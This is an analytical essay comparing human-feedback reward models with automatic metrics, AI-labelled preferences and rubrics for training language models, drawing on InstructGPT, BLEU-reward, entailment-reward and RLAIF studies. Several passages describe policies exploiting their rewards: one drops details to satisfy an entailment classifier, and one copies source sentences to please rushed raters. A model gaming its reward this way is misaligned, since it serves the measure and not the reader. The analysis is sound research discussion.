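Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors whose rankings had trained the reward model. The preference also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, even though those prompts should have suited GPT-3 better.

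### Public task collections as a baseline

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks written with instructions. The tasks include classification, question answering, translation and summarization. The researchers trained each model on about a million examples and kept the version that scored highest on their reward model. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

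Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The public datasets had a narrower range of inputs, and researchers had built them around tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. The second reason is the closest the study comes to the debate about metrics. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career has many good answers, and a metric that counts the words shared with one of them would give most of the others low scores.

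But FLAN and T0 learned by imitation, not from a metric's score. The result therefore shows that letting metrics guide the choice of tasks can serve users badly, but it doesn't show that a metric makes a bad reward. Feedback also wasn't InstructGPT's only advantage over these two models. The model that only imitated the contractors' answers beat FLAN about 70% of the time and T0 about 73%, and InstructGPT beat that model by almost the same margin. Examples of the right tasks seem to have mattered about as much as feedback.

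From the models' results against the imitator, the log-odds formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat FLAN 87% of the time and T0 88%, roughly nine points more than raters' direct comparisons showed. Other estimates that link separate comparisons, such as the 37% and 45% for WebGPT, could be wrong by a similar amount.

### Higher preference, lower benchmark scores

While raters' preference for the models rose, their scores on several public benchmarks fell. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text, the kind of text from which GPT-3 had first learned, into the reinforcement learning. In addition to the reward and the KL penalty, the policy then maximizes a term for how probable it finds that text:

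objective = average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(z)

R is the reward after the KL penalty, as in the 2020 experiment, z is a piece of pretraining text, and γ is the weight of the added term. The models OpenAI calls InstructGPT include this term. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most plausible continuation of a scene.

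| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Imitation | Feedback | Feedback with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Training on feedback alone lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, far more than imitation did. Adding pretraining text to the training recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on translation. The recovery was weaker when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP in that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5, while InstructGPT scored only 15.2 even with the pretraining text.

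A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, to 2.0 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained and the reward fell sharply. Staying close to the starting model evidently does not protect all of its skills.

Some of the loss may come from how these benchmarks score answers. F1 here measures how closely an answer's words match those of a short correct answer. If the correct answer is "25 to 44", "It was people aged 25 to 44" scores only 0.6, although it is just as true. A model trained to please readers may well write the longer version. HellaSwag doesn't have this problem because it is multiple choice, and its score fell by only 3 points. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the score rose by 10. But the worked examples show the model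 what form the answer should take, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the loss came from the form of the answers and how much from reduced skill.

Adding pretraining text changed the SQuADv2 score by 18 points but did little to change how often raters preferred the model. The raters judged responses to customers' prompts, few of which were reading comprehension exercises. Automatic scores were useful here for checking abilities that the preference data didn't cover, even though nobody used them as a reward.

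For summarization, Ouyang and colleagues report ROUGE-L scores of 0.225 for the imitation model and 0.227 for the policy trained with feedback alone, so their scores barely differed. They report the same scores for the news articles and the Reddit posts, to three decimal places for all twelve models, which suggests that one set is a copying error.

### No policy trained on a metric

These experiments compared human feedback with imitation, prompting and training on public task data. They extend the claim that feedback beats imitation well beyond Reddit posts, and their imitation baselines were trained on better examples than the 2020 experiment used. But none of them trained a policy on ROUGE, BLEU or any similar score, so they add little direct evidence about whether feedback beats an automatic metric.

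The missing run would have taken no more of raters' time, because a program could have scored new answers against those already written by demonstrators. Nakano and colleagues had some 6,200 such answers, and Ouyang and colleagues had twice as many. Krishna and colleagues had earlier found that ROUGE-L scores on ELI5 answers were not meaningful, which gave Nakano and colleagues a reason to doubt ROUGE as a measure of long answers, and so also as a reward. But in summarization, a reward that was poor on its own did no visible harm when Paulus and colleagues combined it with imitation, so ROUGE still needed to be tested as a reward for long answers. For general instructions, no such test came until 2025, when Chang and colleagues ran one with BLEU.

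### How developers use preference data now

Developers still use human comparisons to train commercial models. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reprints a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's report on the model's training and testing. According to the passage, Anthropic works with data platforms whose workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers. The Opus 4.8 passage shows that people still choose between outputs, but it doesn't give the number of choices or their weight relative to other sources of reward.

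Other developers train on a learned reward without collecting any new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe for training an open language model after pretraining. The policy writes new answers to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores them. The recipe doesn't use the dataset's preferences during reinforcement learning. The method is still called reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the policy learns about human taste only through a reward model that somebody else trained.

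The *Rufus-Air* team also subtracts a penalty proportional to the answer's length, so its reward combines a learned score with a simple automatic one. Training on the full, unfiltered set of prompts noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding, a problem much like InstructGPT's.

Developers have also replaced some human raters with language models, which make the comparisons. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes this move beyond human-annotated data to AI feedback. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can do without a preference model.

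## When does an automated score do as well as human feedback?

In the 2020 experiment, ROUGE scored summaries against references that raters often liked less than the summaries themselves. Researchers have since tried automatic metrics with better references, scores that target a single fault, and language models in place of human raters. Some of these automated scores have performed nearly as well as reward models trained on human choices, and a few have matched them.

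### What poor references do to a metric

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) measured how much a metric depends on its references. They took 100 articles from CNN/DM and 100 from XSum, a set of BBC articles with the opening sentence removed and used as the reference summary. Three crowd workers judged each reference and each summary from 18 model set-ups. They marked whether it was faithful to the article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

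The table gives the share of summaries judged faithful and the average relevance. Instruct Davinci is one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

| Summary from | Faithful, CNN/DM | Relevance, CNN/DM | Faithful, XSum | Relevance, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned on the references | 97% | 4.38 | 57% | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |
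| Instruct Davinci, five references in its prompt | 98% | 4.49 | 77% | 4.33 |

Few of the XSum references are faithful, partly because each is the opening sentence of a BBC article and often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Including five of these references in the prompt made Instruct Davinci's summaries much less faithful.

The reference summaries also distort ROUGE scores. Zhang and colleagues compared how ROUGE-L and the human ratings ranked the set-ups, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DM but −0.27 for faithfulness on XSum, where set-ups with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be rated less faithful. Metrics agreed better with people on the qualities that the references themselves had.

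Zhang and colleagues then paid six experienced freelance writers $4 an article to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words, with three writers on each article. When they recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with these summaries as the references and changed nothing else, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive. They call this an initial study, and it tests how well the metric ranks whole systems, which is easier than scoring the single outputs that training relies on.

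The writers' summaries were about as good as Instruct Davinci's. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful, compared with 98% of the model's, and rated them slightly higher for coherence and slightly lower for relevance. Six annotators then compared 100 pairs of similar length and had no overall preference, because individual annotators leaned consistently in opposite directions.

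Even good references therefore stop being a useful target once a model writes as well as the people who wrote them. This had happened with the Reddit references and OpenAI's policy.

### BLEU with references from strong models

A language model can also supply the references. Chang and colleagues tested this with prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They had other models answer 889 of these prompts, used those answers as references, and counted how often the answer the user chose got the higher BLEU score.

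| Predictor | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

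The paper reports 75.6% for the largest reward model in its introduction but 77.6% in its results. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU with five references did either as well as the reward models or slightly worse.

In 2020, ROUGE agreed with raters only about 57% of the time on the supervised models' Reddit summaries, but that test was harder. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, whereas Chatbot Arena pairs usually come from two different models, and Chang and colleagues left out pairs that users had called a tie. Both differences make the better answer easier to spot in the Chatbot Arena test. Choosing the longer text also worked better there than on the Reddit pairs. The rise from 57% to 74% therefore overstates how much the references helped. The comparison between BLEU and the reward models is more reliable because both were tested on the same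 pairs.

Overlap with a reference answer measures quality best when a good answer has to contain particular words. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shared with the reference its headings for the two languages and the correct figure, 6.1 billion, while the other answer gave wrong figures. BLEU agreed poorly with users on mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can be written in many ways. It came closest to matching the reward models' agreement with users on writing and code.

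Long references also weakened BLEU, because they contain many word sequences that appear in neither answer, and these obscure the differences between the two. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long. This may explain why BLEU predicted users' choices less well with Gemini's references.

Summaries played little part in any of this. In a larger analysis of about 18,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, only 390 asked for one.

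### Training a model on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and a program compared each answer's score with those of the other seven:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. BLEU therefore only has to rank a model's answers to the same prompt, and its scores don't need to be comparable across prompts.

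Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 prompts, out of a pool of 50,000, on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the trained models on four benchmarks. The table gives each model's average score, including one from a longer imitation run reported in the paper's appendix.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
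| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B, clearly worse on the smaller Qwen model, and slightly better on Llama. Random rewards gave almost no improvement on one Qwen model and made the other worse, so the gains from BLEU came from the information in its scores.

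The 40.0 for imitation overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because one pass through 5,000 examples takes about an eighth as many training steps as reinforcement learning with eight answers per prompt. When Chang and colleagues gave imitation the same 1,250 steps, it scored higher than training with BLEU on both Qwen models and higher than training with the reward model on the smaller one. BLEU did about as well as human feedback here partly because human feedback improved little on imitating good examples.

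BLEU training worked best on prompts where the model's answers were furthest from the references. In runs on 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 after training on those prompts, 40.7 after training on a random selection and 33.4 after training on prompts where its answers were closest to the references. The untrained model scored slightly higher than that last group, at 34.3, presumably because answers already close to their references left little to learn.

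### What the human judges found

GPT-4.1 mini might favour a style that people don't like, so two co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They had not seen the models' outputs before and didn't know which model produced each answer. One co-author judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other co-author did so in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good.

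Those percentages count every tie in BLEU's favour. Of the 240 judgements, 96 were outright wins for the reward model and the other 144 were ties or wins for BLEU. Both judges had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 pairs, so at least 57 judgements were ties and BLEU won at most 87 outright. A result of 96 to 87 would be close to even, but the reward model's lead was larger if there were more than 57 ties. Either way, the sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for human feedback.

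VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking program, rated the BLEU-trained model's answers as more accurate than those of the model trained with a reward model on two of three sets of questions, and about equally accurate on the third. Good reference answers contain correct names and numbers, and BLEU directly rewards a model for repeating them, while a reward model has to identify correct facts without access to the reference.

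### Two less favourable tests

Jiang, Wang and colleagues at Huawei also trained Qwen2.5-7B on BLEU with the same algorithm, but got a worse result (*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, 2026). They used 10,000 prompts with references from GPT-4o mini and averaged scores over five benchmarks. Training on BLEU raised the average from 11.6 to 31.6, but training with a reward model reached 37.3 and imitation reached 36.3. Chang and colleagues used different benchmarks, so only the gaps between methods are comparable. The gap is probably wider here partly because Jiang and colleagues drew their prompts at random, which had also lowered the BLEU-trained model's score by several points in the earlier experiment.

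They had more success with a different way of comparing an answer with its references. GPT-4o mini lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks out the keywords for each point in the reference, which make up about 15% of its text. A program then finds the same keywords in the policy's answer and scores each key point:

score = length of the longest shared keyword sequence ÷ length of the longer keyword list

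If the reference's keywords for one point are "tax", "Monday" and "appeal", an answer with "tax" and "appeal" scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. An answer that repeats "tax" ten times scores only 1 ÷ 10, so repeating keywords doesn't raise the score. The overall score combines the average over the key points with small automatic checks on features such as length and formatting.

This reward reached 39.8, 2.5 points above the reward model. Unlike BLEU, it leaves the policy free to vary the phrasing of most of the answer. But the scoring is automatic only after a language model has selected the words that matter and written the checks. Most of the benchmarks also used language models as judges, so the result doesn't establish that people would prefer these answers.

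Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found that training on a metric can even make a model worse. They started from versions of Qwen2.5 already tuned to follow instructions and had GPT-4 score the results from 1 to 5. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.59 before further training, 3.37 after training with ROUGE-L as the reward, and 3.99 after training with a reward model.

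Their references included Reddit answers, the output of an older OpenAI model and ordinary web documents. Imitating them lowered the score to 2.59, which strongly suggests that the references were worse than what the model could already write. Chang and colleagues had started with models without instruction tuning, which had much more to gain from their references.

Poor references can't be the whole explanation, though. Li and colleagues also trained PrefBERT, a small model that compares an answer with the same kind of reference but has learned which differences matter from 19,000 rated examples. Training with PrefBERT as the reward gave a score of 3.98, as good as training with the reward model, which has 20 times as many parameters. Even a flawed reference can be useful if the metric doesn't penalize every difference from it.

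### Whose judgement is in the references?

BLEU contains no human preferences, but its references may. What follows is an interpretation, which none of these experiments set out to test.

Claude and GPT-4o got some of their style and judgement from training on human preferences. When BLEU rewards a policy for resembling their answers, the policy picks up some of what they learned from raters. The developer doesn't have to pay for a reward model, but still benefits from comparisons that another company collected. On this view, the experiment with BLEU is stronger evidence that human feedback can be reused at low cost than that a model can do without it.

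The evidence is mixed on whether preference training makes a model's references better. Stronger models gave better references, but they also know more and make fewer mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even without preference training. The weakest reference model was also instruction-tuned, yet its references did worse than choosing the longer answer. Jiang and colleagues took all their references from GPT-4o mini, which also had preference training, and BLEU still fell well short of a reward model.

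In the main training runs of Chang and colleagues, the references came from an existing dataset. People had written 45.2% of the answers in the pool from which the training prompts came, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. In runs with 1,000 prompts, this mixture gave a score of 45.3, against 42.9 with references from OpenAI's o4-mini, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's. Purely model-written references were therefore not the best. (Gemini's averaged 670 tokens, while training capped the policy's answers at 512, so the brevity penalty probably lowered almost every score.)

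Training separately on the human-written and model-written references would help settle the question. If BLEU did as well with the human-written references alone, preference data reflected in the references could not explain its success. People would still have supplied the standard, but by writing answers rather than choosing between them.

### Rewarding only what the source supports

A score may also do well if it has to measure only one thing. At Google, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded summaries for being supported by their source. They used an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It needs no reference summary and had learned from general examples of entailment, not from anybody's preferences between summaries. The reward was:

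R = (1 − α) × log P(article entails summary) − α × log(π ÷ π₀)

The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀, which had learned to summarize by imitation. A smaller α lets the policy move further from π₀ to increase entailment.

Three raters judged each summary of 100 XSum articles, answering yes or no to each question. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters.

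| Summary from | Supported by the article | Covers the main point | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum reference | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |
| Imitation | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

The reward doubled the share of supported summaries and improved two qualities that it did not measure, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8. Because the reference summaries contained so many unsupported claims, a developer who relied on ROUGE would have rejected the version that raters judged best.

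The policy achieved part of this by shortening its summaries, from about 22 tokens to 18. In the run with the stronger penalty, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases where the classifier's label had changed during training, and in 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail. One summary had said that two people were arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, but a later version said only that they were arrested. Leaving out a detail removes the risk of getting it wrong, but readers of this summary no longer learn what the police suspected.

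A version with 220 million parameters took this much further and wrote summaries half as long as the references. Even the large policy exploited the kinds of errors the classifier missed to some degree. The classifier accepted 94.7% of its summaries, while raters found only 56.6% supported. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title that the article didn't mention. The classifier missed many of these, so training against it could not remove them.

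On Reddit posts, Roit and colleagues also compared their entailment policy with the human-feedback policy from Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. The classifier accepted 99.4% of the entailment policy's summaries and 94.6% of the human-feedback policy's. This comparison is weak because the entailment policy was trained on the classifier's score. The entailment policy also scored higher on a separate measure based on question answering, 77.6 to 74.2, but nobody asked people which summaries they preferred. The classifier already accepted 94.1% of the imitation model's summaries, so there was little left to correct.

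An entailment reward can thus correct a specific fault in a model that already summarizes well. It can't teach a model what to include, because a short, vague summary may follow from the article just as a useful one does.

### Preference labels from a language model

The closest match between human and automated feedback comes from experiments that kept the 2020 method and replaced only the raters. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models on OpenAI's pairs of Reddit summaries, one with the raters' original choices and the other with choices made by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on each reward. Only the source of the labels was meant to differ, so this is a much cleaner test than comparing human feedback with BLEU or entailment.

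To label a pair, PaLM 2 was given the post, the two summaries and instructions like those given to raters, and it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2". Because the order of the summaries affected the answer, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. On pairs where the rater was confident, PaLM 2 agreed with the rater 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73 to 77% agreement estimated for people, but the comparison favors the model because confident choices are usually easier to predict.

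People judged the trained policies' summaries:

| Policy | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels | Imitation | 71% |
| Human labels | Imitation | 73% |
| AI labels | Human labels | 50% |
| AI labels | Reddit references | 79% |
| Human labels | Reddit references | 80% |

The small differences between the two policies are not statistically significant, and in direct comparison people chose each equally often. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the imitation model, but they still beat it after a correction for length. AI and human labels also worked about equally well for helpful conversation. For harmless conversation AI labels worked better, with 88% of responses judged harmless, compared with 76% for human labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

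In a read-through of the summaries, the policy trained on human labels sometimes seemed to invent plausible details, and the one trained on AI labels sometimes seemed less fluent. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these impressions may not hold in general.

The labeler doesn't have to be larger than the policy. When the two were the same size, people preferred the trained policy to the imitation model 68% of the time, although the labeler agreed with raters on only 62.7% of pairs. The labeler's random mistakes may have partly cancelled out, as raters' mistakes do.

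Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model. During training, the small labeler rated each summary directly, and the reward was its expected rating on a scale from 1 to 10:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Lee and colleagues rescaled this score to lie between −1 and 1. The resulting policy beat the policy trained by imitation 74% of the time, and beat the policy trained with a reward model that used the same labeler 60% of the time. They suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the policy's summaries grew less like the ones the reward model was trained on.

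Human feedback was less likely to have a hidden influence on this experiment than on the one with BLEU, because PaLM 2 had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning. People still influenced the labels, since the detailed instructions resembled those for raters and Lee and colleagues chose the prompt whose labels agreed best with human choices. That choice raised agreement on summaries only from 76.1% to 78.0%, so the AI labels did not depend much on it.

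The result also depends on what raters could judge in 2020. AI labels matched one set of human comparisons of short Reddit summaries, but they might do worse against specialists judging a medical report. Lee and colleagues recommend carefully trained human experts for fields such as medicine and law.

### Model judges with a list of criteria

More recent work often gives the model judge a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to a particular prompt should do. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to turn such a list into a reward. In its simplest form, each criterion c gets a score and a weight w, and the reward is the weighted sum:

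r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when an assistant should refuse a request, a good answer might have to explain the risk, decline, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. A reward model returns a single number, so judging these parts separately makes it easier to see why an answer scored badly.

Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with their own reward model, using GPT-4o mini to check answers against rubrics. The rubric reward scored 37.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 28.3 on the 3-billion-parameter version, while the reward model scored 37.3 and 28.8. The two performed almost equally in this test, although language models did much of the judging.

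The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with a definite answer worked better than using either alone. The survey also describes QuRL, a method that writes a rubric for each question from material on the web, so that people don't have to. When people do write the rubrics, they state their standards in advance instead of revealing them through thousands of choices. That takes less labour, but it leaves out qualities that people recognize but wouldn't think to list.

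### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics a program can compare the final result with the known answer, and in coding it can run the solution against a set of tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats this as a rubric with a single criterion:

r = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

A reward based on checking the final answer can be better than human preferences, since a rater may choose a confident wrong solution over a clumsy correct one. A good checker also accepts "0.5" where the reference has "½", which BLEU would count as a mismatch. The wording and length of the explanation don't affect the score.

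Such checks can also miss errors. Faulty code may pass an incomplete set of tests, and a solution may reach the right number by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalize bad steps a right-or-wrong reward would miss. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the more basic limit is that the method needs a correct answer to check against.

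Good summaries of the same post may include different facts, and the best choice depends on who will read the summary and why. A program can check the length, and an entailment classifier can estimate whether the source supports each claim, but neither measures whether the summary includes what the reader needs. "A young man asks for advice" would pass both checks as a summary of the post by the 18-year-old who wondered whether he and a classmate were a couple, even though it tells the reader almost nothing about the post.

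## Why did raters teach models to copy in 2019, and what changed in 2020?

Raters need to read the source carefully to judge whether a summary tells readers what they need, and OpenAI's first raters may not always have done so. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers on raters' choices, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, used nearly the same method on Reddit posts and got summaries that largely paraphrased the source. They had overhauled how they managed raters, but they had also changed the models and the training.

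### A model that copied

Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. For each dataset, they used the data-labeling company Scale AI to collect about 60,000 human choices, each picking one of four summaries. Their main models went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on reference summaries. For comparison, they trained one model to imitate reference summaries and another by imitation followed by human feedback.

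The table shows how many of each model's sentences were copied whole from the source, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers themselves judged accurate. The copying figures come from OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which accompanied the paper.

| Summary from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
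| GPT-2, no further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| References | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The policy varied what it copied. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but this share fell to 0.2% for posts that opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". However, GPT-2 already skipped such openings before any feedback, so the researchers could not credit the reward model with this behavior.

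The policy was trained on 60,000 comparisons, and raters preferred its copied summaries to the references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text, which can be extracted without a model, choosing them over the policy's summaries on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

### Why copying paid

Ziegler and colleagues told raters that a good summary is useful, accurately states the important points and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that doesn't appear in the text. They didn't mention copying. For news articles, they added that a summary is bad if it includes quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article, a fault that copied text never has.

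One explanation is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Before training, about one in five of GPT-2's summaries was accurate. At that rate, a random set of four would include at most one accurate summary about 82% of the time. If that summary was a copied passage, a careful rater should have chosen it.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight preference into a habit. Raising the share of copied sentences on Reddit from 4% to 71% multiplies the odds of copying by about 64. By the formula for the ideal policy, with the penalty weight β at its Reddit value of 0.03, that takes a reward advantage for copied text of only:

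0.03 × ln 64 = 0.12

The researchers had scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 on GPT-2's own summaries, so an advantage of about an eighth of a standard deviation would have been enough. This rough calculation treats a summary as either copied or not. It also assumes an ideal policy, which actual training falls short of, so the real advantage was probably larger.

Raters also preferred copied text to the references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at capturing the overall message, so the need for accuracy doesn't explain this preference. In its post, OpenAI suggests that raters wanted to work quickly and followed a rule, "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes much less time than working out whether a paraphrase is true. Such a rule would also explain why raters were nearly evenly split between the policy's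 summaries and the opening sentences, since both consisted mostly of copied text. But the researchers inferred the rule from the raters' choices and don't report directly observing anyone use it.

Scale's quality control was poorly suited to catching such a rule. A few trusted raters learned the task from the instructions and about 100 comparisons made by the researchers. When several of these raters agreed on an item, Scale mixed it into its freelancers' work as a test and removed freelancers who did badly. This catches careless or random answers, but if the trusted raters also favored copied text, freelancers who did the same would have passed. The test items also came from untrained GPT-2, so they became easier to recognize as the policy's writing changed.

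The pace of data collection made the problem worse. Ziegler's team collected raters' choices while the policy was training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return each choice, so a poor rater's choices could enter the training data before anyone noticed. The researchers accepted this risk because collecting every choice on GPT-2's original output gave worse summaries. Raters preferred the Reddit summaries from continuous collection to those from the other method 64% of the time according to the paper's results, or 71% according to its introduction.

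### Carelessness or a different standard?

When two of the researchers chose the best of four Reddit summaries, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The main text of the paper reports 46% agreement between researchers and raters, but an appendix table lists 38% for that comparison and 46% for agreement between raters. The same mix-up appears in the figures for another task, so the researchers probably copied the main text's numbers from the wrong row.

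The correction matters because it changes the likely cause of the disagreement. Suppose that raters shared the researchers' standard but made more random mistakes. If each person finds the best option with probability q and spreads any mistakes evenly over the other three, two people with the same q agree with probability:

q² + (1 − q)² ÷ 3

The table's exact figure for agreement between researchers, 61%, implies a q of 0.77, and the 46% agreement between raters implies a q of 0.65. With those values, a researcher and a rater should agree about 52% of the time. They agreed only 38% of the time, which is below the rate within either group. On the other task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, the same calculation predicts 47% and the table gives 44%.

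Raters thus seem to have disagreed with the researchers about summaries consistently, as if following a rule of their own. The evidence is limited because the researchers labeled only 100 Reddit items and the 38% has a standard error of 5 points. If the main text's 46% is right, random mistakes could explain most of the gap.

### How the 2020 team managed its raters

Stiennon and colleagues recruited raters through the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge and the freelancing site Upwork. According to OpenAI's announcement of the 2020 results, about 80 raters were paid by the hour rather than by the summary. That removed one reason to rush, although they still had to meet a minimum speed.

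Before hiring most of the raters, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters and then wrote the instructions. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

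In the regular work, a rater first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. The rater then read the post and chose a summary, marking their confidence on a nine-point scale. The order matters because someone who has already read the post fills gaps in a summary without noticing. It also makes copying less useful as a shortcut, since the rater has to interpret each summary before seeing where its sentences came from.

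Other raters also judged between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons. The researchers used these shared comparisons to measure agreement and showed raters where they had differed. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the raters who performed worst.

The instructions also changed, and now listed six qualities for raters to consider, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Essence meant how well the summary represented the post. A passage copied from the wrong part of a post is accurate but fails on essence, which ranked higher.

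The team also collected comparisons in large batches and trained each policy against a fixed reward model, which left time to check the data before training. Most batches included pairs comparing a supervised model's summary with a reference summary. Raters preferred the reference at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that their standards did not drift.

On pairs of summaries written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and raters with one another 69%. These percentages aren't directly comparable to those from 2019, when people chose among four summaries, so it is more informative to compare rates within each year. In 2019, raters and researchers agreed with each other less often than members of either group agreed among themselves, while in 2020 they agreed at least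 as often.

Researchers and raters also responded similarly to copying. On the same pairs, researchers chose the summary that copied more from the post 62% of the time, and raters chose it 58% of the time. Since the researchers tended to prefer that summary too, the raters' moderate preference for copying doesn't suggest that they were using it as a shortcut for judging quality.

The 77% figure is favorable in some respects, because Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person had no preference, and the pairs came from only one model. Across the whole training set, they estimate that raters agreed with them about 73% of the time. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

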